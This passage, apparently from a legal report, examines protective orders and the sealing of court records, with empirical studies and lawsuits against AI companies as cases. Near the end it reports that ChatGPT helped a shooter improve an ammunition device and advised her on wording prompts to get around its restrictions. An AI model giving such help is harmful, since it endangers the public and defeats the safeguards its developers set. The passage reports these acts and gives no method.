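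These sums exaggerate the extra cost to the company, because its lawyers have to check the files for relevance and privilege anyway. That review has still been expensive. Endo cites a 2012 RAND study that put the cost of producing electronic documents at about $18,000 per gigabyte, most of it for lawyers' review. Software can now do much of the first reading for far less money, which weakens the argument that nobody could afford to check.

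Under a blanket order, the company can mark a file as confidential in an instant, but the plaintiff's lawyer must then store it securely, get signatures from witnesses before showing it to them, and pay for any challenge. This gives the company a reason to mark too much. NYP's *Defendants Response to Motion for Protective Order* (2026), a defendant's brief in a lawsuit brought by the US Justice Department, defends letting either side "bulk designate" its documents. In the *Stipulated order re training date inspection protocol* (2025), the parties in the Manhattan cases agreed to label all of OpenAI's training data as attorneys' eyes only, but kept the right to contest that label later.

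One compromise lets the company label documents confidential broadly at first and justify a label only when someone wants to use or share the document. Opposing lawyers may care about only a few hundred files out of five million, and a company can defend that many labels.

### How often judges refuse

For decades, defenders of current practice told Congress that stipulated protective orders, which the parties agree to, were rare and that judges examined them carefully. Engstrom and colleagues tested this using the dockets (the running lists of filings and rulings) of more than 2.2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2012. They searched nearly 80 million docket entries for the phrase "protective order", labelled 2,250 of the matches by hand, and used those to train software to classify the rest. The software identified stipulated orders with 98% accuracy.

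About 45% of the requests for protective orders were joint. An older study of three courts, which opponents of reform had relied on, put the share at 17% to 26%. Judges granted about 96% of the joint requests, even though Engstrom and colleagues counted partial refusals as refusals. Judges refused 3.6% of joint requests in injury cases, slightly below the average of 4.1%. Of the 727 judges who ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 392 (54%) never refused one.

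That last figure is less damning than it sounds. A judge who refused requests at the average rate would have about a 35% chance of refusing none of 25 requests (0.959^25), and about a 1.5% chance of refusing none of 100. Refusals were also concentrated in a few places. The researchers read a random sample of 100 refusals, and 23 came from three judges in the federal district that includes Los Angeles.

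The approval rate may be high because lawyers propose only what they know a judge will accept, so the researchers also read 300 approved orders to check how carefully judges had reviewed them. Only 32% mentioned good cause, and 17% gave a reason specific to the case. In the three circuits that require a finding of good cause even when the parties agree, the figures were 24% and 12%. In at least 78% of the 300 orders, the judge changed nothing of substance, and often just crossed out "proposed" and signed.

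Some judges may have discussed the terms in a hearing or through a clerk, which the docket would not show. If that were common, judges should rarely refuse a second, corrected request. But in cases with two joint requests and one ruling, the refusal rate was 7.7%, higher than average. The researchers put little weight on this result, since such cases may differ in other ways. Their data are also old and leave out state courts. They measured how closely judges looked at the orders, so they cannot tell how many of the orders hid a danger.

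Endo found a similar result in a smaller, later sample of 100 proposed orders from January 2018. Judges approved 83 unchanged, edited 12 and refused 5, but later approved revised versions of those 5. Every proposal was for a blanket order. More than half of the approved orders included no specific reason for secrecy, and the dockets showed no outsider intervening to contest a confidentiality label. The sample is too small for precise national rates, but it suggests that little had changed since the larger study's data ended.

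A review of *Secrecy by Stipulation* in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that judges welcome agreed motions as a break from picking winners and losers, since both sides are happy.

### What confidentiality buys

Plaintiffs' lawyers mostly accept these orders because they want the documents soon. Lance Cooper, who sued General Motors over a fatal crash, gave Engstrom and colleagues this reason. In an example from Endo, two parties ended a dispute over deposition transcripts by agreeing to keep them confidential, without resolving whether the law required their production.

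Wang's ruling on the 20 million ChatGPT logs supports the same conclusion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had failed to explain how its users' privacy was at risk given the protective order. Without that order, she might well have let the publishers see far fewer logs.

But some of the delay that a protective order avoids is delay the defendant threatened to cause. Engstrom and colleagues describe a study by Chelsea Hanlock of lawsuits against New York police officers, in which most of the agreed orders justified secrecy partly on the ground that the city would not otherwise produce the documents, even though the discovery rules already required it to produce relevant evidence. An order that saves time in one case can also create more work in later ones. In the early lawsuits against cigarette companies,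 protective orders stopped plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they had found, so each had to start from nothing against a much richer opponent.

Defenders of these orders also warn that, without them, judges would protect privacy by refusing discovery altogether. Engstrom and colleagues answer that a risk serious enough to justify refusing discovery would surely be good cause for a protective order. That seems right, so judges could enforce the good-cause requirement without exposing real trade secrets.

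Nobody has measured how much time blanket orders save. In the larger study, 40% of the cases in which a judge fully refused a joint request never got a protective order, so at least some parties can manage without one. The study does not report whether discovery was slower in those cases.

The case is stronger for protecting people who never chose to sue, such as the ChatGPT users in those 20 million logs and the friends who spoke at a teenager's memorial. Endo found protections for third parties in 86 of the 95 approved orders. Their privacy is a reason to hide names and private conversations, but it does little to justify hiding a memo about why the company released a model.

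### One sentence that changes who finds out

Cooper's clients in the General Motors case were the parents of Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse who died when her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway. They discovered that the ignition switch was defective, that some people at the company had long known this, and that newer Cobalts had a different switch. They wanted to warn other drivers, but a stipulated order from 2011 forbade it. General Motors recalled about 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, and the defect was eventually linked to 124 deaths.

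Kevin Vincent, a former chief lawyer of the federal road safety agency, said the agency could have acted sooner if it had had the Meltons' evidence. The agency had an obvious reason to blame a court order for a defect it missed, but the order did stop the family from telling the agency what they knew.

A sharing provision could have changed that. It might read, "Lawyers may give protected material to a government safety agency, or to a lawyer in a similar case who agrees in writing to obey this order." This would have let Cooper write to the road safety agency in 2011 and show another family's lawyer which documents to ask for. It would not have let him tell the drivers, who would have had to wait for the agency to act. Without such a provision, a regulator may be able to subpoena the evidence, but it first has to suspect that the evidence exists.

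One judge is managing the families' ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco together, so their lawyers can expect to work from a common set of documents. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 are outside that group. If the families found a warning, whether the attorneys general could see it without requesting it themselves would depend on a sentence like this one in the protective order.

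Requiring a company to justify each confidentiality label that is challenged can also help safety warnings reach the public. Suppose a family's lawyer challenges the labels on 200 safety reports. If the protective order sets no deadline for the company to defend them, the reports stay secret until the lawyer pays for a motion, which may not help the client. If a label instead lapses unless the company defends it within 14 days, the company has to decide which of the 200 labels are worth defending, and the family could then publish the other reports.

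Four features suggest that an order is too broad.

| Warning sign | What it does to safety evidence | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mass designation | A warning becomes secret before anyone has judged whether it should be | The company may mark only passages whose disclosure would cause a harm it can name |
| No deadline for defending a label | A wrong label can last for the whole case | A label lapses if the company does not defend it in court within 14 days of a challenge |
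| Automatic sealing | A company's stamp closes a court filing without a judge's decision | The company must justify each request to seal |
| Destruction with no exception for regulators | Copies outside the company disappear when the case ends | Lawyers may first give safety evidence to the responsible agency |

Judges do object to some of these when they review them. Of the refusals that Engstrom and colleagues read, 54% cited a clause that would have sealed court filings automatically, and 45% cited a category of documents that was too broad or vague. The researchers found many of the same errors in orders that judges had approved. One such order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, let the parties mark as confidential anything they believed in good faith was "not generally known". If any of this material appeared in a brief, the whole brief went under seal, and the confidentiality continued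 after the case ended.

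## Sealing court records and getting them unsealed

Judges are supposed to apply a much stricter test before sealing a court record than before signing a protective order, but the largest study of the federal courts suggests that many do not.

### What a sealing order should contain

Suppose an AI company asks for summary judgment, and a family's lawyer responds by filing the company's 40-page internal report on how its chatbot answered suicidal users. The company marked every page confidential in discovery and now wants the whole report sealed.

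In most federal courts, the company needs a compelling reason to seal a record. Judges accept only a few, such as protecting trade secrets, privileged legal advice, medical records, children's privacy or a criminal investigation. Damage to a company's reputation is not enough. ACC Docket's *Federal Courts Bring Renewed Scrutiny to Requests to Seal Documents*, an article for corporate lawyers, describes a construction-equipment dealer that predicted "devastating consequences" if customers learned that its supplier had threatened to drop it. An appeals court still refused to seal the case.

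The judge then has to make specific written findings on what harm disclosure would cause and why it outweighs the public's interest. Merely claiming that the report is commercially sensitive should not be enough. The judge should also review the report "line-by-line" (a phrase The Volokh Conspiracy quotes from an appeals decision) and seal as little as possible. If three pages contain a trade secret, the court should black those out and publish the other 37.

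Judges should lift a seal once the reason for it ends, and Engstrom and colleagues quote a decision that requires them to do so "at the earliest possible moment." Setting an end date is the simplest way to make this happen, because the company must then return to court to justify any extension.

*Shane Group v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan*, decided in 2016, shows why a judge should review a sealing request carefully even when both sides want secrecy. Michigan residents accused the insurer of fixing prices with hospitals, and their lawyers agreed to settle for $30 million, although the residents' expert had estimated the damages at $118 million. Both sides had filed their main motions and all the exhibits under seal, so the people covered by the settlement had to decide whether to object without being able to read them. The appeals court unsealed everything. According to ACC Docket,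 the parties had defended the secrecy with one-sentence reasons that might have justified a protective order but not a sealing order.

### How the test varies between courts

Each federal appeals court, or circuit, sets the test that trial courts in its region use to decide whether to seal a record. Circuits differ in how strong a reason they require and in which filings the strict test covers. Several lawsuits against AI companies are subject to different versions of the test.

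| Circuit | Case in its region | Records that bear on the merits | Papers filed in discovery disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Publishers and authors against OpenAI, in Manhattan | Compelling reasons, with specific findings | A weaker presumption of access |
| Fifth | xAI and X against Apple and OpenAI, in Texas | Compelling reasons, with line-by-line review | The same test, because every filed document counts as a judicial record |
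| Ninth | Tumbler Ridge families against OpenAI, in California | Compelling reasons | Good cause, if the dispute is unrelated to the merits |
| Eleventh | *Benavides v. Tesla*, in Miami | Close to good cause for at least some records | No presumption of access |

The leading Ninth Circuit decision on sealing, *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), arose from a police detective's lawsuit against the city. A newspaper asked to see sealed files, and the court upheld an order opening them. It held that keeping records sealed requires "compelling reasons supported by specific factual findings" (quoted in Engstrom, 2026, *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure*, a letter proposing a national rule on sealing). Embarrassment or the risk of further lawsuits is not enough. But the court kept the lenient good cause test for papers attached to "non-dispositive" motions, which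 cannot end the case.

That exception left a large gap. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group*, drivers said that a faulty electrical part could make their vehicles stall. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have made Chrysler warn owners while the lawsuit continued. The judge treated the request as a non-dispositive motion, applied the good cause test and kept the exhibits sealed. A consumer group appealed, and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that the strict test applies to any motion that is "more than tangentially related to the merits". It sent the case back to the judge.

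In a lawsuit over a chatbot, the strict test should therefore apply to evidence attached to a request for an immediate safety warning, but usually not to evidence attached to a discovery dispute.

Trial courts also write local rules, which lawyers and clerks may consult before they read any appeals decision. *Sealed Justice* (Ardia, 2025) examined more than 700 of these rules and found that 41 of the 94 federal districts had no general rule on sealing. Only 11 stated the test that their own circuit requires in civil cases. Some local rules contradict their circuit's test. Engstrom and colleagues point to Chicago's federal court, where the local rule allows sealing for "good cause" although the appeals court above it requires a compelling interest. In Nebraska, a document already covered by a protective order can be sealed without asking a judge, so a company can keep a court record from the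 public by labeling it confidential.

### California's rules for the San Francisco cases

The coordinated ChatGPT injury cases are in a California state court, so the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not govern them. California's sealing rules grew out of a 1999 decision by the state's Supreme Court, which reviewed a judge's closure of parts of a trial between the actors Sondra Locke and Clint Eastwood. The California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment gives the public a right to attend civil trials. The U.S. Supreme Court has not decided whether it does.

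Under Rule 2.550 of the California Rules of Court, a judge may seal a record only after making five findings. The judge must find that an "overriding interest" outweighs public access, that this interest supports sealing the record, and that there is a substantial probability disclosure would harm it. The judge must also find that the sealing is narrowly tailored and that no less restrictive measure is available. The order must state the facts behind these findings and seal only the pages or passages that need it.

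Rule 2.551 sets the procedure and bars a judge from sealing a record merely because both sides agree. Suppose a family's lawyer wants to file OpenAI test results marked confidential but sees no reason to seal them. Under the rule, the lawyer files a redacted version publicly, gives the court the full version under temporary seal, and notifies OpenAI. Unless OpenAI requests sealing within 10 days or gets more time, the clerk must put the full version in the public file.

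OpenAI would probably meet that deadline for anything important, and the judge would then have to decide. But the deadline at least prevents a record from staying sealed for years because of a forgotten label.

These two rules do not cover discovery motions or the records attached to them. If the family's lawyer first files the test results to show that OpenAI is withholding similar ones, Rule 2.550 does not protect the public's access to them. The rule applies once someone uses the results at trial or as the basis for a ruling on something other than discovery.

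### What federal judges do with sealing requests

Engstrom and colleagues, the Stanford-led team that counted protective orders, used the same approach to study sealing. They trained software to find sealing requests and rulings in the dockets of more than 2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2011, then read more than 600 of the rulings.

About 3% of the cases had at least one sealed document, but that includes many lawsuits that ended before anyone filed much evidence. Among cases that reached summary judgment, about 10% did. The number of cases affected by sealing rose from roughly 5,800 for those filed in 2005 to nearly 7,800 for those filed in 2011, mostly because the courts had more cases.

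About a third of the sealing orders came at summary judgment, when the public has one of its strongest claims to see the evidence. Only about 12% concerned discovery disputes.

The table applies the findings to 1,000 requests. The figures on the other side's response come from the software, and the rest come from the rulings the researchers read.

| What happened | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
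| The other side contested the request | About 70 (1 in 14) |
| The other side expressly agreed | About 180 |
| The other side did not respond | About 750 |
| The judge granted the request in full | 960 |
| The judge granted part of it | 16 |
| The judge refused it | 24 |
| The judge cited any legal test | Just under 500 |
| The judge applied the law to the facts of the case | About 100 |
| The judge made a particular finding of fact | About 30 |
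| The judge sealed an entire filing | More than 500 |
| The judge refused because a narrower step, such as redaction, would do | Fewer than 10 |

The software gave a higher refusal rate, about 11%. The researchers think it misclassified some other rulings as sealing decisions, and they give an example of how this could happen. Suppose the software labels 200 docket entries as rulings on sealing, but 30 of them concern something else, such as a request for more time. If judges refused 7 of the 170 real sealing requests and 15 of the 30 other requests, the software would report a refusal rate of 11% (22 of 200), although the true rate was about 4%. Law Street Media's *Motion to Seal* reports that the legal-data service Docket Alarm found that federal judges granted 88% of civil sealing motions in full and 4% in part.

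As with protective orders, a high grant rate alone proves little, because lawyers may file only the requests they expect to win. The researchers accept this and instead criticize how the judges explained their decisions. A careful judge should have had no trouble writing the required findings for a strong request, yet about 97% of the orders had none.

To check whether the judges had relied on good arguments in the requests without repeating them, the researchers read 40 requests behind orders that contained no legal reasoning. Of these, 58% cited a legal test, but almost always just by mentioning a local rule in passing. In about 40% of all the orders, the judge had signed a party's own draft with little or no change.

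Judges who named a test most often chose good cause, which is the wrong test for most filings in most circuits. When the researchers looked only at summary judgment in circuits that clearly reject good cause, 32% of the orders still relied on it. Judges also did not appear to examine injury cases more closely. They granted 98% of requests in tort cases, which include most injury lawsuits, and 95% in other cases.

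The sample of about 600 rulings is large enough to support these conclusions. The true share of rulings containing a finding of fact could plausibly be 2% or 5% instead of 3%, but it could not be a majority.

It is harder to tell how many of the sealed documents should have been open, because someone would have to read them to find out. A judge who seals a page of medical records without giving reasons has ignored the rule on findings but may well have reached the right result. The best indirect evidence of overuse is the share of orders that sealed an entire filing, since few briefs contain only confidential information.

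The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The newest cases date from 2011 and the last docket entries from 2014, so the study cannot show whether judges became stricter after *Shane Group* and *Center for Auto Safety*. ACC Docket reported that trial judges were examining sealing requests more closely after *Shane Group*. Engstrom and colleagues say they have no reason to believe practice has changed drastically, but they have not measured it. Their data also exclude state courts, so they cannot show how state judges in San Francisco apply Rule 2.550.

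### Why so few people object

Newer figures suggest that opponents still rarely contest sealing. In *Judicial Secrecy*, Rowe (2025) found more than 30,000 cases with a motion to seal in federal civil dockets from 2019 to 2023. She reports that parties tried to seal basic legal arguments and even quotations from published court opinions. According to Engstrom and colleagues' summary of her other results, the other side ignored the motion in about 85% of these cases, and in nearly 90% in 2023.

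Outsiders rarely intervened to oppose sealing. Rowe's search found 5,746 cases with a motion to seal in 2023, and outsiders intervened to oppose sealing in fewer than 0.3% of them, or at most about 17 cases nationwide. Her keyword searches can miss objections worded in unusual ways, but her results are close to the Stanford-led team's figure of 1 in 14 from a decade earlier. Her results cover objections, not rulings, so they don't show whether judges have become stricter.

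The lawyers involved often have little reason to oppose sealing. A plaintiff's lawyer usually earns a share of the money recovered, and time spent opposing a seal rarely increases that amount. By the time a court is asked to seal a document, both sides have often treated it as confidential for months under a protective order. The client may also have medical bills and want the case to end.

Disputing every document can also be slow, and judges are reluctant to start such disputes. In one case that lasted ten years, the court appointed a "Seal Team", which included the litigator Stokes, to narrow the disagreements over sealing.

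### What Reuters found in product cases

In 2019 Reuters published an investigation of sealing in lawsuits over dangerous products. Two of its reporters described the work to Congress in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion* (Levine and Girion, 2019). The team used software and manual checks to examine 90 million court actions in 3.2 million federal civil suits filed from 2006 to 2016. It found that judges had allowed sealing in at least 65% of the product-liability cases.

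That is far above the 3% that the Stanford-led team found for all civil cases. Product cases involve more internal company documents than most lawsuits. Courts also group thousands of them before one judge, and a single sealing order can apply to all of them. If Reuters counted each grouped lawsuit separately, a few orders could account for much of the 65%.

For the second part of the investigation, reporters spent several months reading the dockets of 115 of the largest federal coordinated proceedings over products, which together included nearly 250,000 lawsuits. In 55 of the 115, parties had filed information relevant to public health or safety under seal, according to Claims Journal (2019). In about 47 of those 55 (85%), judges gave no explanation for the sealing. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) reports that judges sealed entire arguments about the strength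 of the evidence in at least 31 of the 115.

The reporters could not read the sealed documents either. They worked out the contents from unredacted passages and other public filings and counted only the clear cases, so they would have missed any hazard that the parties had hidden completely. The count also includes evidence that a company might have rebutted at trial, so the 55 groups of products were not necessarily all dangerous.

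Even so, Arthur Miller, who had said in 1991 that this kind of evidence was missing, told Reuters that its analysis helped fill the gap. He said the analysis also suggested that judges were not protecting the public interest as they should.

In one case in the investigation, a judge relied on evidence that the public could not see. West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, in 2001. Three years later Judge Booker Stephens ruled that the state's evidence could convince a jury that Purdue's sales pitch was full of dangerous lies. He kept that evidence sealed, and Purdue settled for $10 million almost immediately. Stephens told Reuters that he sealed the case "because both sides agreed and asked me to seal it".

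The public learned what was in the records in 2016, after someone leaked copies to the Los Angeles Times. The records showed that the drug often wore off well before the 12 hours Purdue had promised, leading some patients to take larger, more dangerous doses. Purdue said it had always given the US drug regulator everything the regulator required. If that is true, the sealing mainly kept the evidence from doctors and patients.

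### The sealed rifle case in Montana

The lawsuit that might have warned the family of Gus Barber, the boy killed by a Remington rifle in 2000, was hard even to identify because the court had sealed the record and listed the case as "Sealed v. Sealed", according to Engstrom and colleagues. The family of Brent Aleksich, whom the same model had wounded, filed the suit against Remington in federal court in Montana in January 1991. They alleged that the rifle had a "propensity to unexpectedly discharge" and that Remington knew or should have known about it.

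Gus's father, Rich Barber, later campaigned to open the file. The non-profit law firm Public Justice announced in April 2012 that it was asking the court to unseal the file. The court granted part of the request in September, almost 12 years after Gus's death.

Levine and Girion report that other courts also sealed evidence about the trigger, in case after case from the early 1980s. In 2014 a judge in Missouri refused to seal documents showing that Remington had known of the problem since the late 1940s. By then, people had blamed the trigger for nearly 200 deaths.

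A court was keeping evidence of a defect secret while another family used the same model of rifle. Opening the file might not have saved Gus, because the Barbers would still have had to hear about it and stop using the gun. No federal safety agency could have ordered a recall, because Congress excluded guns from the authority of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Some of the story was already public, since a Texas jury had awarded about $17 million in 1994 to a man who lost a foot when his Model 700 fired.

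Publicity also has a limited effect on gun owners. Remington later settled a class action by offering to replace the triggers on about 7.5 million guns, while denying that they were defective. By the time a judge approved the deal in 2017, owners had filed only about 22,000 claims, or 0.3% of the number of guns covered.

But a warning can save lives even if it reaches few people. If openness had prevented 5 of 100 later deaths, nobody could say which five people it had saved. Rich Barber may be right about his son, but a single case cannot settle the question. The argument for opening such records depends on how many people are exposed to the danger, which could be a very large number for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

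### Getting a sealed record opened

An outsider first has to notice that a record is missing. Federal courts put their dockets online, where a sealed filing normally leaves an entry. The entry might describe the filing, as in "Sealed Declaration in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment", or just read "Sealed Document". Redacted briefs and the judge's opinions may reveal more. Levine and Girion say Reuters learned what was in sealed records about the baldness drug Propecia only because lawyers' filing errors left parts of the records readable.

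The next step is to check whether a court ever issued an order sealing the record. Engstrom and colleagues found more cases with sealed documents than cases with sealing orders. They suspect that parties sometimes seal documents under an old protective order or a local rule, without a new decision by a judge.

The outsider then asks to intervene, as happened recently in *Hugo Gonzalez, et al. v. The Geo Group, Inc., et al* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. Five men had sued GEO, a private company that runs prisons and immigration detention centres, over alleged assaults and inadequate medical care. In February 2026, two local news outlets, a free-speech organisation and an immigrants' rights coalition asked to join the case to unseal records. Judge Jesus Bernal allowed them to join on 7 April.

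In the Ninth Circuit, an outsider who wants only to see court records can intervene in a lawsuit without the overlapping legal claim or defence that is normally required. GEO therefore argued that the groups were too late, because they had waited more than a year after it asked for the sealing. Bernal replied that courts have accepted delays of several years when someone asserts the public's right to records.

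GEO also said that it would not have filed the documents if it had known they might become public. Bernal answered that the right of access belongs to the public. That seems fair, since GEO had used at least some of the documents to ask for summary judgment. But if judges open more records, companies may file less.

GEO had also asked to seal nearly all of a statement explaining why the records should stay secret, which left the groups unable to answer it. Nobody in the original lawsuit objected. Bernal ordered GEO to publish the statement and one exhibit, because they described the records only in broad terms and did not meet even the good cause test. In discussing which test applied, he repeated the older distinction from *Kamakana* between dispositive and non-dispositive motions and did not mention the newer test from *Center for Auto Safety*. The omission did not change the outcome, but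 a judge who overlooks the newer test could keep too much sealed.

While reviewing the file, Bernal discovered that he had never ruled on one of GEO's sealing requests. An October 2024 order was titled as granting permission to file under seal, but its text only gave GEO one more day to file its motion. The documents had stayed sealed for 18 months without a decision. They remained sealed for the time being because his order settled only the groups' right to take part. He set a hearing on unsealing for 18 May, 15 weeks after the groups had filed.

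At that stage, the side that wants secrecy has the burden of proof and must justify each redaction. The outsider does not have to show that the public needs the record, which would be hard to do without reading it. The judge can release some pages and keep others sealed.

The process can take much longer than in the GEO case. Reuters asked for the Propecia records in September 2019, and they became public in January 2021. Either side can usually appeal a decision on sealing without waiting for the lawsuit to end. Judges often delay the release during an appeal, because nobody can make a published document secret again.

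An appeal can change how a judge handles a whole group of cases. In July 2018 Judge Dan Polster, who was managing nearly 2,000 federal opioid lawsuits in Ohio, refused to let news organisations see federal data on opioid shipments. The appeals court overturned that decision in June 2019 and criticised the sealing in his court. Polster then allowed much more information to become public, according to Levine and Girion. An appeals court can also tell the trial judge to reconsider with proper findings, which prolongs the dispute.

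Getting a record unsealed is simpler in the San Francisco chatbot cases. Rule 2.551 lets any member of the public ask the judge to unseal a record without first intervening in the case, and the judge must apply the same test as for a new request to seal. Since one judge manages all the cases, one successful request could unseal a document that matters in dozens of them.

Someone still has to pay a lawyer to make the request. Reuters' *The quiet consensus fueling US court secrecy* (2026) reported that Public Justice and a few other non-profits do this work, and that Stanford's legal profession centre was hiring a lawyer in August 2026 whose job would include challenging sealing requests. The centre's researchers were also writing to the chief judges of the federal appeals courts about local rules that contradict those courts' decisions.

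## Trade secrets, private chats and dangerous details in AI court records

AI companies that ask a judge to seal a court record usually argue that it contains a trade secret, someone's private conversations, or details that could help a reader hurt people. Any of these can be a good reason to seal. But such material rarely fills a whole document, so a judge can often redact it and leave the rest open.

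### What counts as a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it. A company that wants to seal a passage as a trade secret should be able to explain how a competitor would use it.

A company can easily argue that model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, are trade secrets, because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Weights seldom need to be in a court file, since nobody can identify a hazard by reading them. Source code and training methods are also strong candidates for trade secret protection. The harder disputes are over documents that describe how a company builds and runs its models.

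When Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI over its use of their articles, OpenAI asked an Ontario court to seal parts of the evidence it had filed. The court found that disclosing details of OpenAI's infrastructure posed a real and substantial risk of competitive harm, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc*. Ariganello, who summarised the ruling for a law firm, reports that the judge was more sympathetic because OpenAI, as the defendant, had not chosen to litigate. OpenAI had also limited its request to narrowly chosen sensitive passages. A US judge would apply a different test, but a narrow request with evidence of competitive harm should have a good chance there too.

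Information must also stay secret to count as a trade secret. In a separate lawsuit against OpenAI in British Columbia, the plaintiff opposed sealing partly because some of the information was already public. His lawyer offered the judge a publicly filed affidavit as an example. According to Canadian Lawyer, OpenAI's lawyer immediately objected that nobody should have filed it publicly. Companies have reason to object quickly, because one that leaves a secret in an open file for months will have trouble arguing that it is still secret.

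### Why a bad test result is usually different

A company could lose customers if a warning that its chatbot encourages self-harm became public, and it may call that a competitive harm. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed a similar argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about test data that pesticide makers give the government. The Court accepted that health and safety data can be a trade secret, because a competitor could use the data to get its own product approved. But it added that if the data reveal harmful side effects and sales fall, the loss comes from customers valuing the product less, not from the company losing an edge over its competitors.

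That case concerned compensation from the government, not sealing, but the distinction works well for AI. A competitor can't build a better chatbot by learning that another company's model failed 12 of 100 suicide tests. If the result were a trade secret because a competitor might use it to win customers, every dangerous defect would be a trade secret. Sealing evidence because it is embarrassing would also make the most serious warnings the easiest to seal, since worse evidence is more embarrassing.

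Some parts of a safety test can still be real secrets. If the test questions become public, developers can train their models on them, and later models may pass without being any safer. A report might also explain a failure by describing the training method that caused it, or list fixes that did not work, which would save a competitor the cost of trying them. A judge could handle an imaginary test report like this:

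| Passage in the report | What the judge could do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave harmful advice in 12 of 100 test conversations about suicide | Leave it open | Customers and regulators can use it, but a competitor can't copy it |
| The 100 test conversations | Publish a few and seal the rest | The test stays usable, and readers can see what it was like |
| A description of the training change that engineers blamed | Redact the technical steps only | The public can still learn that a training change caused the problem |
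| The score at which a filter blocks a message | Seal it until the company changes the filter | People could use it to get past the filter |
| A manager's reply that the launch date will not move | Leave it open | It is embarrassing and nothing more |

Outsiders can't judge from a handful of examples whether the test was fair. The plaintiff's experts can see all 100 conversations under a protective order, but they may not be able to tell anyone else what they found.

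### Private conversations

Federal filing rules already require lawyers to shorten children's names to initials and birth dates to the year, but chat logs can need much more protection. The side that wants secrecy should identify whom disclosure would hurt and how. The harm depends on whether that person is the user, someone the user wrote about, or someone not involved in the lawsuit.

The law protects a user's privacy less after death. In most US states, a person's own claim for invasion of privacy ends when they die, but relatives can have a privacy interest of their own. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government withhold photographs of the body of Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer who had killed himself, to spare his family. That was a freedom-of-information case, but a judge could give similar weight to a family's wishes about a suicide note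 in a chat log.

The user may also have written about friends, classmates, teachers or a former partner, none of whom agreed to be in a lawsuit. Replacing a name with "a friend" or "his teacher" usually removes nothing the public needs, because the case is about what the chatbot did. People who knew the user may still recognize the person.

People who used ChatGPT but have no connection to the lawsuit have the best claim to privacy. The 20 million logs in the Manhattan copyright case came from such users, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang again relied partly on the protective order when she refused to reconsider making OpenAI produce them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). But if a lawyer attached one of those conversations to a motion, a judge would need a reason beyond the protective order to seal it.

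A conversation can often identify someone without naming them. Suppose a user mentions in a chat that they live in a certain town of 2,400 people, work as a nurse, and have a child with epilepsy. If 1 in 50 residents is a nurse, that leaves 48 people. If 1 in 100 of those has a child with epilepsy, the expected number of matches is about 0.5, so anyone who fits the description is quite likely to be the only one. A lawyer can usually avoid exposing the user by filing the number of harmful conversations and the chatbot's side of a few of them, with the user's messages paraphrased.

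### Adam Raine's transcripts

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (November 2025) explains why the company filed Adam Raine's chat transcripts under seal. OpenAI said that his parents' complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, so its response included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life. It said it had limited what it quoted publicly because such cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling.

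OpenAI still used the sealed material in its public arguments. It argued in its filing that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he started using it. The public therefore learned one of the most sensitive facts in the transcripts but could not read the full chat history to check OpenAI's argument.

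In an update on 17 December, OpenAI said that the Raines had "elected to keep only a select portion" of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. If OpenAI described the family's position accurately, privacy is a weak reason for sealing the rest, because the family has the strongest privacy interest in it. It was still defensible for OpenAI to file the transcripts under seal at first, because a court can unseal them later.

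Families don't always need a court to get a relative's chat logs. Edelson, the Raines' law firm, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that many families do not realise they can get them. A protective order would not normally cover a copy obtained without the court.

### Dangerous details

A chat log may contain instructions for making a weapon. No special sealing rule covers such passages, so a judge has to decide whether the risk that someone will follow them is a compelling reason to seal them. It should be when the instructions are specific and workable, because the public can learn that a chatbot gave them, and roughly how good they were, without seeing the instructions themselves.

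For example, according to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, after earlier calling it "super cute". Readers learn what the chatbot did but not how to improve the device. A redacted court filing could help show how dangerous the answer was by also disclosing whether the chatbot refused at first, how many steps it gave, and whether it corrected a mistake in her plan.

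A company may want to argue that the instructions its chatbot gave are easy to find online. That could help its defence, since the chatbot would have added little to the danger, but it would weaken a request to seal the instructions. The company could correctly reply that a chatbot can gather scattered facts into one clear plan, but that would concede much of what the plaintiffs say about its product.

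Once a judge seals the instructions, the public has to rely on the lawyers' descriptions of them. A plaintiff's lawyer will probably call them detailed and the company's lawyer will call them vague. The judge could ask the two sides to agree on a neutral summary, or have an independent expert write one.

Instructions for defeating an AI system's safeguards need different treatment, because the company can fix the weakness. Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to word her prompts to get around its restrictions. A judge could seal such advice for, say, 90 days and make the company explain any request to extend the seal. If the advice still works after a year, the company's failure to fix the weakness is important safety evidence.

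### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded.

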